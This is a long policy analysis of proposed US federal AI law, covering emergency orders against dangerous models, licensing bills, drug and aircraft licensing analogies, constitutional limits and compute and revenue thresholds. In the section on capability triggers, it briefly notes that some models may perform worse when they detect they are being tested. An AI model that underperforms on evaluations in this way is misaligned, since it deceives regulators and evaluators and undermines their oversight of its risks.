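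| 30 July | 59 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the company can challenge it in court |
| 28 October | 149 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The public would have had the model for 15 days, including five after the verifier recognized the danger. The company could have ended access sooner by switching the model off itself on 11 June. If it fixed the problem on 1 July and applied to have the order lifted that day, the Secretary would have to answer by 15 July.

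The order would stop customers from asking the model for more help, but it couldn't take back instructions they had already saved. The company's records might help the police identify those customers, though section 8 doesn't explicitly let the Secretary make the company search those records.

If the company had published the weights on 1 June, the order would achieve much less. The company would have to remove its download page and stop distributing the model. The order wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, because it applies only to the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A website hosting the company's official copy might fall into that last group, but one hosting a stranger's copy probably wouldn't. The company also couldn't force anyone to install a safer version.

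For an open model, the Secretary would have to act before publication. Section 8 would allow this if the evidence showed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the developer's transparency report isn't due until the model is released, so the Secretary might receive it only when the weights become public.

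## What would a federal licence for AI models involve?

A licensing law would avoid this timing problem, because a developer would need an official's approval before publishing the weights. Senator Adam Schiff introduced such a bill, the MONITOR Act, around the start of December 2026. Licensing laws can restrict developers to very different degrees, depending on their details.

### The parts of a licence

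A licensing law has to settle eight matters:

- The forbidden activity, which might be training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or selling it for a particular purpose.
- The application, meaning the evidence a developer must submit and who has to produce it.
- The standard, or how safe a model has to be.
- The burden of proof, which normally falls on the applicant.
- The deadline for a decision, and what happens if the official misses it.
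- Conditions, such as a rule that the developer may release the model only with fine-tuning switched off.
- Revocation, which lets an official withdraw an approval when new evidence appears.
- Appeal, either to a more senior official or to a court.

The deadline matters most when the agency is short of staff, since a missed deadline may mean either automatic approval or an indefinite wait.

### What the MONITOR Act would require

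According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organizations would carry them out. The bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, so a developer could have a federal licence for a model and still break state law by releasing it.

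The licence probably wouldn't cover training or internal use. Hashim and colleagues mention approval only for release. They say a different bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have models tested before internal deployment and is the first to address the pace of AI development directly. On their account, a company could train a model and use it to build a successor without applying for a licence.

The senator's earlier statements suggest that he also wants some oversight before release. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors within AI companies and said that legislation should require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A month later he called for monitors to ensure safety "as these frontier models are developing", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.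 Such a monitor could watch a training run without having the power to forbid it.

Hashim and colleagues don't report the bill's safety standard, its deadline for decisions or its appeal process. They call the bill a licensing regime, which implies that the developer has to show its model is safe and must wait if the government is slow. A single exception, such as the American AI Security Act's rule on missed deadlines, could change that.

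The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but wouldn't require developers to get approval before a release. Under the MONITOR Act, a private verifier's report would presumably inform officials' decision on whether to approve a model. If officials routinely followed the verifiers' recommendations, the verifiers would in effect decide which models were licensed.

### Two earlier proposals

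In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime covering sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have run the regime and audited applicants. To keep a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents.

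These conditions concerned the company's procedures more than the danger of any particular model. The framework also used the word "registering", which made it less clear whether companies would need permission or only have to file a form. The senators never turned the framework into a licensing bill. Their 2025 bill on testing by the Energy Department only calls for advice on licensing.

Mitt Romney and four other senators (one Republican, two Democrats and an independent) introduced a more detailed proposal on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it would not have objected to a model that might escape its developer's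 control unless the model also posed one of those risks.

The office would have designed a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have run the test itself, sent in the results and given written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The head of the office, an under secretary, could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the developer hadn't sufficiently mitigated the risks.

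The bill had a useful way to measure those risks. The office would have estimated how easily someone could create each kind of threat without a covered model, and the test would have measured how much a model added to that baseline. A model that only repeated a textbook would have added little. But the baseline would have risen as smaller, unregulated models improved, so a later frontier model could have passed while giving an attacker more help than an earlier model that failed.

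S. 5616 would not quite have created a licence. The under secretary could have reviewed a model but didn't have to. The bill would have made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to knowingly deploy a model that the under secretary had prohibited, but it wouldn't have forbidden a developer to launch during a review. A regulation on timing could have added a waiting period. Without one, a developer could apparently have sent its notice and released the model on the same day.

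A developer that received a prohibition would have been entitled to an explanation, and could have asked for another review within 90 days or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have had 90 days to decide. The bill authorized $50 million for the office. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after it was introduced.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

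Three federal agencies already run licensing systems for complicated and potentially dangerous products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors.

| | FDA: new drugs | FAA: aircraft types | NRC: power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval? | Selling a new drug | Carrying passengers in an aircraft of a new design | Building and operating a reactor |
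| Main evidence | Clinical trials | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents |
| Standard | The drug is safe and substantial evidence shows that it works | The design meets detailed airworthiness rules | There is reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public |
| Review time | About 12 months for a drug with a new active ingredient, or 8 months for a priority drug | Roughly five to nine years for a new type, overlapping with its design | Nearly four years for the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia (2008 to 2012) |
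| Later suspension | The FDA can withdraw approval after offering a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend it at once for an imminent hazard | The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, immediately in an emergency | The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, immediately if safety requires it |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court | National Transportation Safety Board for a revocation, then federal appeals court | Federal appeals court, after any appeal within the agency |

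In all three systems, the applicant carries the burden of proof, and the product stays unapproved until the agency decides. Review can take years even for a modified product. The FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a much older design, ran from January 2012 to March 2017. In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for deciding on new reactors.

All three agencies also regulate products well before they reach the public. A drug company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, and a power company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. An AI licence that applied only to release would take effect later in a product's development than any of these requirements.

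The comparison with drug approval holds best for incentives. A developer knows far more about its product than any official does, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to collect evidence that it might otherwise avoid. Drug companies pay for large trials mainly because they can't sell their drugs without them.

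The comparison with drug approval is much weaker for the evidence. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none of them has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients will have it. The calculation works because future patients resemble those in the trial and don't try to make the drug hurt them. If testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, they have learned much less, because an attacker will look for a wording that works and may then share it with others.

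Officials would also lack a mature standard for licensing models. The FAA bases its rules on decades of crashes and a good understanding of why aircraft fail, but nobody can yet explain a model's behaviour as well as an engineer can explain a wing's. The FAA can write "special conditions" for a new design feature that its existing rules don't cover. An AI regulator could do the same for a new capability if it understood the capability well enough.

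A review lasting years would also be too slow. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released a product based on Mythos 5 in June. Even the FDA's eight-month priority review would have run into 2027, when the model might already have been out of date. AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require another review after a "substantial modification". Reviewers would never finish if that phrase covered every update, but too narrow a definition might let developers sell a version very different from the one tested.

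Revoking an approval would also do little to stop people using an open model, since nobody can recall published weights the way the FDA can recall a drug. The decision to approve a release therefore matters more for an open model than for almost any drug.

### Licensing a company, a training run, a model or a use

Congress could license the developer itself, as Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would. Broadband Breakfast reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter the rest. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company licence lets officials examine management, security and finances together. Because a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, the framework also requires approval for high-risk systems.

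If each training run needed a licence, the government could block a dangerous model before it was built. But officials would have no finished model to test, so they would have to rely on the developer's forecasts. If those were wrong, they might forbid a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, so a pause before training is practical for at least one company.

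Senator Bernie Sanders has a much stricter proposal for the development stage. His bill would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. The suspension resembles a licensing system that isn't yet accepting applications, but the ban is not a form of licensing because no developer could ever qualify for approval.

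The MONITOR Act's licence applies to individual models at release, so officials would have a finished product to test and could approve one of a company's models while refusing another.

Finally, the government could license particular uses. It already does so in medicine, where the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, each for a stated purpose such as finding signs of a stroke in a scan. Licensing by use makes testing easier, since the evaluators know who will use the product and what it is supposed to do. But it would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as using a chatbot to help make a pathogen, because people who intend to do this wouldn't apply for a licence.

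### Prior restraint

A law that requires permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, which US courts almost never allow. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a scandal-mongering newspaper, and in *New York Times v. United States* (1971) it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the secret Pentagon Papers. Drug and reactor licences don't raise this problem because pills and reactors aren't speech. A model is a harder case because it consists of code and numbers and produces words.

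Developers' most useful precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code was protected speech. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion, there was no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to court. The decision has limited weight as a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they ruled. The panel's reasoning is also hard to apply to model weights, because it relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and people do not read weights that way.

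In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The government would make the same argument about a model that can break into a power grid.

Whether a model's answers count as speech is a separate question. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other judges may disagree, and users could also claim a right to receive the answers. A developer would also argue that a test of whether a model helps with pathogens depends on the content of its answers, which usually makes a law harder to defend.

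Even then, the government might win if the danger were serious enough. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even though the ban restricted speech based on its content. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

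If courts treated releasing a model as fully protected speech, the design of the licence would be crucial. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, must approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and must get a prompt decision from a judge. An AI licence modelled on drug approval would fail this test, because it would put the burden on the applicant and let the government block a release by doing nothing. Anthropic's draft bill, which makes the government persuade a judge, would fit *Freedman* much better, but it is much less like a licence.

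The objection is probably weakest for a closed model, which a company runs as a commercial service, and strongest for open weights, where the licence would restrict publication itself. But approval before release would also matter most for open weights. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by limiting the licence to a few measurable dangers, setting a short deadline and guaranteeing quick review in court.

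### Delegation

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency. Under *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, so a developer could challenge in court a law that told officials to approve "safe" models without defining the word.

This objection would probably fail. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for this reason only in 1935, and has since accepted some extremely loose instructions. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld a system for licensing radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A rule like the one in S. 5616, limited to five kinds of weapon and a measured baseline, gives far more guidance. But several current justices want a stricter test, so Congress would be wise to name the dangers and state roughly how much risk is too much.

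Developers also couldn't easily rely on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to challenge a licence. That case requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, and a statute that expressly forbids release without approval provides it. The case would be a much bigger obstacle for an agency that tried to create a licence under an older law.

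The MONITOR Act's private verifiers raise another delegation problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy programme because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. By the same reasoning, a verifier could test a model and recommend refusal, as long as a government official made the decision and didn't merely sign the report.

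### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. How much process a company gets depends partly on whether it already has a licence. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a benefit counts as property only if the person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. A first-time applicant might have no such claim if the statute left approval to an official's discretion, but it would have a stronger claim if the statute said that the official "shall" approve every model that meets the standard.

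A company that already has a licence is in a stronger position. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer's licence before a full hearing, after a drug test on his horse. But it faulted the state for not guaranteeing him a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could probably also suspend an approved model before a full hearing if it offered one within days or weeks.

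Secret tests would cause more difficulty, because a company that learns only that its model failed a classified test can't show that the test was wrong. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged the president's order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, but had no right to the classified evidence. A licensing law could go further than *Ralls* requires and let company lawyers with security clearances examine the classified evidence too.

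Rules can also violate due process if they are too vague to tell people what the law forbids. The usual remedy is for the agency to publish its standard and let developers ask whether the rules cover a planned model. The agency could still keep its test questions secret.

### The hypothetical release under a licence

The developer with $6 billion in revenue over the past three years finishes its model, trained with 5 x 10^26 operations, on 1 March. If the MONITOR Act is in force and covers the model, a verifier has to evaluate it and the company has to get approval before releasing it.

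If the verifier takes 30 days and the regulator then has 90 days to decide, approval could come as late as 29 June. At the FDA's standard pace, it would come the following March. The company's revenue averaged about $5.5 million a day over those three years, so losing all of it for 90 days would cost about $500 million. The real loss would probably be much smaller because the company would still be selling its older models.

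If the licence covers only release, the company's engineers could keep using the new model while the company waits for an answer. By the time the answer arrives, they might have used the model to write much of the code for its successor.

Now suppose the verifier finds that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, the company refuses to add stronger safeguards, and the regulator turns down the application. Releasing the model would then be illegal, even though nobody has shown that a catastrophe is imminent. The company could appeal, fix the model and reapply, or keep it for internal use.

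If the company does fix the model, it might get its licence in July and want to let customers fine-tune the model in August. Fine-tuning could remove the safeguards on which the approval depended. A condition in the licence could forbid the new feature, or the statute could treat it as a substantial modification and require another application. Without either provision, the company could add the feature without further approval, and the licence would cover a model that no longer behaved like the one the verifier had tested.

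## Which models and companies should a federal law cover?

Legislators can decide which models and companies a federal law covers based on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company that built it, or what the model can do. The bills before Congress mostly use computing power and company size, which a developer can work out from its own records before anyone tests the model.

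### Computing power

A compute trigger counts the arithmetic operations that go into training. Researchers commonly estimate the total with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 x active parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so only those active parameters count. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion per token counts as having 50 billion.

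A developer that trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would use 1.2 x 10^26 operations, just above the usual legal threshold of 10^26. A developer that trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would use 9 x 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

The main advantage of a threshold based on training computation is that a developer can estimate before training begins whether the law will cover its model. The threshold is also a tolerable guide to danger, because models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. But better training data, tools that a customer connects to the model, and more time spent working on each problem can all make a model much more capable without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

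The compute threshold also misses specialized models. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 cover only a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, using an estimated 2 x 10^24 operations. It would fall below the compute threshold in both laws and probably outside the definition too. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

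A developer that wanted to avoid the law could stop training at 9.9 x 10^25 operations. It could also train a small model on a large one's answers, since the operations used to train the large one apparently wouldn't count towards the small one's total.

#### Training after the first run

The July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or person grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has nearly the same counting rule.

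Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 x 10^25 operations, and then spends another 2 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.04 x 10^26. If the law counted only the first run, the model would be exempt.

Reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of the computation used to train a model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. If a law counted only the initial training, it would cover a model trained this way only when the total computation reached about twice the threshold its drafters intended.

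The wording is still open to dispute. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, most of which the developer throws away. "Computing for" reinforcement learning naturally includes that work, but a developer close to the threshold might count only the operations that adjusted the weights. The regulator could settle this by publishing a counting method.

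### Company size

A company's revenue and spending show whether it can afford to comply, but only indirectly whether its models are dangerous. A test based on company size is therefore more useful for setting how much paperwork a developer must complete than for deciding whether the law should cover that developer.

The FRONTIER Act mostly uses size to decide how many duties a developer has. Frontier developers of any size owe the basic duties, and the larger tiers add frameworks, audits and outside assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act was narrower, because a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. The July bill made that figure the threshold for its middle tier instead.

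Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to models that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, and that a company offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Baker Botts gives the size tests in the framework that Anthropic published in June and used as the basis for its draft bill.

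| Proposal | Which models? | Which companies? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier (July text) | Over 10^26 operations | Any size |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
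| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| SB 53, basic tier | Over 10^26 operations | Any size |
| SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Over 10^26 operations | Any size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training computation | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
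| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | "Advanced" models, no figure reported | No size test reported |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models, no figure reported | No size test reported |

Hashim and colleagues compare the last two bills without giving a threshold for either. Senator Schiff's 3 December announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", but a statute would need more exact wording.

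The figures are hard to compare directly because some cover one year and others three. The FRONTIER Act's $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, so SB 53's revenue test is about 30 times as high. The hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue over three years meets every revenue test in the table except possibly the AI Kill Switch Act's. Its new model has earned nothing yet, so that Act might not cover the model during its first year on sale, unless "the system" includes earlier versions.

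#### Rich companies with little revenue

Whether a company must meet all of a bill's size tests or only one matters as much as the thresholds themselves. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover laboratories with modest revenue but very large budgets. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion company with almost nothing on its website, and it predicts that the bill would reveal what the company has been doing.

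The FRONTIER Act treats a developer as large only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test, so a company that had spent $9 billion and sold nothing would stay in the basic tier. It would have to provide a transparency report on release and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or summaries of the risks from internal use. Most of the danger from a company that sells nothing would come from internal use. Anthropic's framework would cover the same company on spending alone. Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act would also cover it, but the revenue threshold would then have to rise, because otherwise a much smaller company could be treated as large.

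A similar gap exists at the top, where a company with $4.9 billion in revenue and $40 billion in spending would not need a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards.

A company might also try to appear smaller by moving its AI work into another firm. To prevent this, both laws add up the finances of affiliates. But the FRONTIER Act defines affiliates as controlling or controlled by one another "through an intermediary", while California's SB 53 uses "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by copying California's wording.

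### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the Act's thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. No change could take effect for at least 180 days.

This fits badly with the bill's next paragraph, which tells the Under Secretary to aim for the level that covers all the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so they are often a reason to lower a compute threshold. But an Under Secretary who concluded that the right figure was 2 x 10^25 operations could not adopt it.

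In a 2024 study for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it kept halving every eight months, it would fall eightfold in the two years between reviews, so an ability that took 10^26 operations at the first review would take about 1.25 x 10^25 at the second.

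A 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the trend applies to every developer. They found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most at very large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed. If they are right, small developers won't catch up as fast as the eight-month figure implies. The finding is less reassuring about a well-funded developer training at, say, 5 x 10^25.

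New models don't always use more computation than old ones. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because it got better returns from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more again. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model.

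A reasonable argument for raising the threshold is that chips get cheaper. Universities and ordinary businesses will one day be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a law meant for a few leading companies would then cover hundreds. Whether that is a problem depends on why Congress chose the threshold. If Congress wants to monitor the companies at the frontier, the threshold should rise as the frontier moves. If it is worried about models that can help someone make a pathogen, falling prices alone don't justify raising the threshold. Such a model would be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, and perhaps more so because more people could afford to build it, though better defences could reduce the danger.

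As computing gets cheaper, developers could use more of it before reaching the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, without any amendment to the law. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If developers use 40% of that capacity and pay $2 an hour per chip, $100 million buys about 7 x 10^25 operations. When the price per operation halves, the same amount buys twice as many operations, and the law covers fewer models.

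The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan took a more cautious approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the director of CAISI would have recommended changes to the definitions every year from 2028. SB 53 has a similar requirement. Those recommendations could be to broaden or narrow the definitions, but someone else has to act on them. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, or raise or lower the threshold itself. Congress could let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction by replacing "increase" with "adjust".

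### Open-weight models

The most obvious models below the FRONTIER Act's threshold are open ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 x 10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The figure for Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025, is slightly lower. Both were among the best open models when they were released.

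Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different measure, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Open models may also do better on public tests than in real use, so the true gap could be longer. Even a one-year gap is much shorter than the two years between reviews of the threshold. A dangerous ability could therefore appear first in a closed model whose developer must undergo audits and report incidents, and then in an open model whose developer doesn't have to do either.

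The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open models above the threshold, so their developers would have the same duties as developers of closed models. By contrast, FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a transparency bill from Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs that would exempt "fully open-source" models. That exemption makes some sense in a disclosure bill because outsiders can study an open model themselves, but they can also remove its safeguards, so it would make little sense in a bill about catastrophic risk.

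The exemption for "fully open-source" models might cover fewer models than it seems to. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball distinguishes an open-weights release, in which anyone can download the parameters, from an open-source release, which also includes the code and training data. Most companies that publish weights keep their data private, so few models would qualify if a court used Ball's definitions.

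Congress would also have to decide whether the law should cover a start-up that modifies someone else's open model. Suppose it downloads a model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, which suggests that the start-up is exempt. The FRONTIER Act drops those words and counts the original training run towards the model's total, without saying clearly that the same company must have paid for it. The start-up could therefore have to produce a transparency report for a modification that took two days. Exempting every modifier would go too far, because a little fine-tuning is enough to remove safeguards, but Congress could exempt modifications that leave the safeguards working.

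The hypothetical developer could fall outside the law more easily. It has a model trained with 5 x 10^26 operations. It uses that model's answers to train a second one, with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, and publishes the second model's weights. Training the second model takes 9 x 10^24 operations, too few for it to count as a frontier model. The company is as large as before, but its safety framework need not cover the second model, no transparency report is due, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't stop the release under section 8. The drafters evidently knew about this technique, because an emergency order against one model extends to later models trained largely on its outputs. They could have put a similar rule in the definition of a frontier model.

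### What the model can do

A capability trigger measures the danger directly, so it could cover a small, efficient model and leave out a very large but harmless one. The administration's June executive order already uses one, covering models that the NSA judges to have advanced hacking abilities.

Several legislative proposals base their rules on what an AI system can do. Dario Amodei's November outline ties safety standards to capability, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Senator Sanders's proposed ban would apply to AI that exceeds a human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities had become unacceptable. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, so outperforming humans at one task isn't enough to trigger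 the ban, but nobody has an agreed list of the functions or a way to weigh them.

Even a precise capability trigger can be circular. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model that can give a novice substantial help with a pathogen. A developer would have to run the tests to find out whether the law requires them. A developer that never ran them could honestly say it had no reason to think the law covered its model.

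A developer could also deliberately keep a model's score just below the law's threshold by testing it without the tools customers will use, or by giving it too little time to answer. If the law covers models that solve half of a set of hacking problems, a score of 49% may reflect luck as much as ability. Some models may also perform worse when they detect that they are being tested.

The usual solution is to use two triggers. Developers must test models that exceed a compute threshold, and the results determine what else the developers have to do. The FRONTIER Act works roughly like this for large developers, although they choose their own capability thresholds. The remaining weakness is that models below the compute threshold don't have to be tested, so the second trigger never applies to them.

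Congress could use a few public benchmarks as a cheap screening test. If a model matched the scores of an already covered model, its developer would have to put it through the full tests, however little computation it had used. Developers already run such benchmarks to advertise their models. They could score badly on purpose to avoid the law, but they would lose customers.

Developers can also predict a model's abilities by training smaller versions first. These predictions are fairly accurate for average performance but much less accurate for a particular skill, which may appear suddenly. They are therefore more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe.

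The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government, through CAISI, monitor trends in AI capabilities, particularly in systems that research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If models at 3 x 10^25 operations began to show abilities once seen only above 10^26, CAISI could warn the Under Secretary, who could do nothing about the threshold under section 3(f).

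### Who wants a wider law

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defend its narrow scope as protection for smaller companies. Representative Jay Obernolte says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, speaks of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, calls the bill "targeted" and prefers it to a patchwork of state rules in a statement from Obernolte's office.

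The compute threshold already excludes most small firms, for which compliance would be a heavier burden because much of its cost is fixed. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A company that can pay that for a single training run can afford to write a safety plan, whatever its revenue. Size tests are easier to justify for expensive duties, such as an assessment every six months. They would also help a new regulator, which could not supervise hundreds of companies at once.

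Anthropic's framework would also cover Anthropic and its main competitors but leave out smaller developers, so it is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden new rivals. It would do little about a small company that cheaply copies a dangerous ability, but the same is true of any bill with a 10^26 threshold.

Representative Jayapal's charter framework has the widest scope, because it would cover every "AI company". According to Broadband Breakfast, its terms extend beyond catastrophic risk to market power, labour rights and the ownership of infrastructure, and the number of operations used in training is irrelevant to those purposes. But because the framework does not define "AI company", it could cover a hospital that builds a small model to schedule its nurses.

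Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a stricter law more than one that covers more models or companies. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's proposals, according to Common Dreams. That ban could permanently forbid a kind of model that nobody has built yet without affecting any product now on sale. To enforce the ban before such a model existed, officials would have to predict from its design that people could not control it.

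## Should release depend on government approval?

Under a rule requiring government approval before release, developers lose sales while officials decide, but without one the public bears the risk of models that go on sale before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how well anyone can test for them.

### The case for approval

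Fines and lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. The hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue could not compensate the victims of an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, so the worst outcome it faces from a launch is bankruptcy. An approval rule takes effect before anyone is hurt. Opponents reply that officials with the power to stop models could use the same evidence without making every harmless model wait, but that works only if someone finds clear evidence in time.

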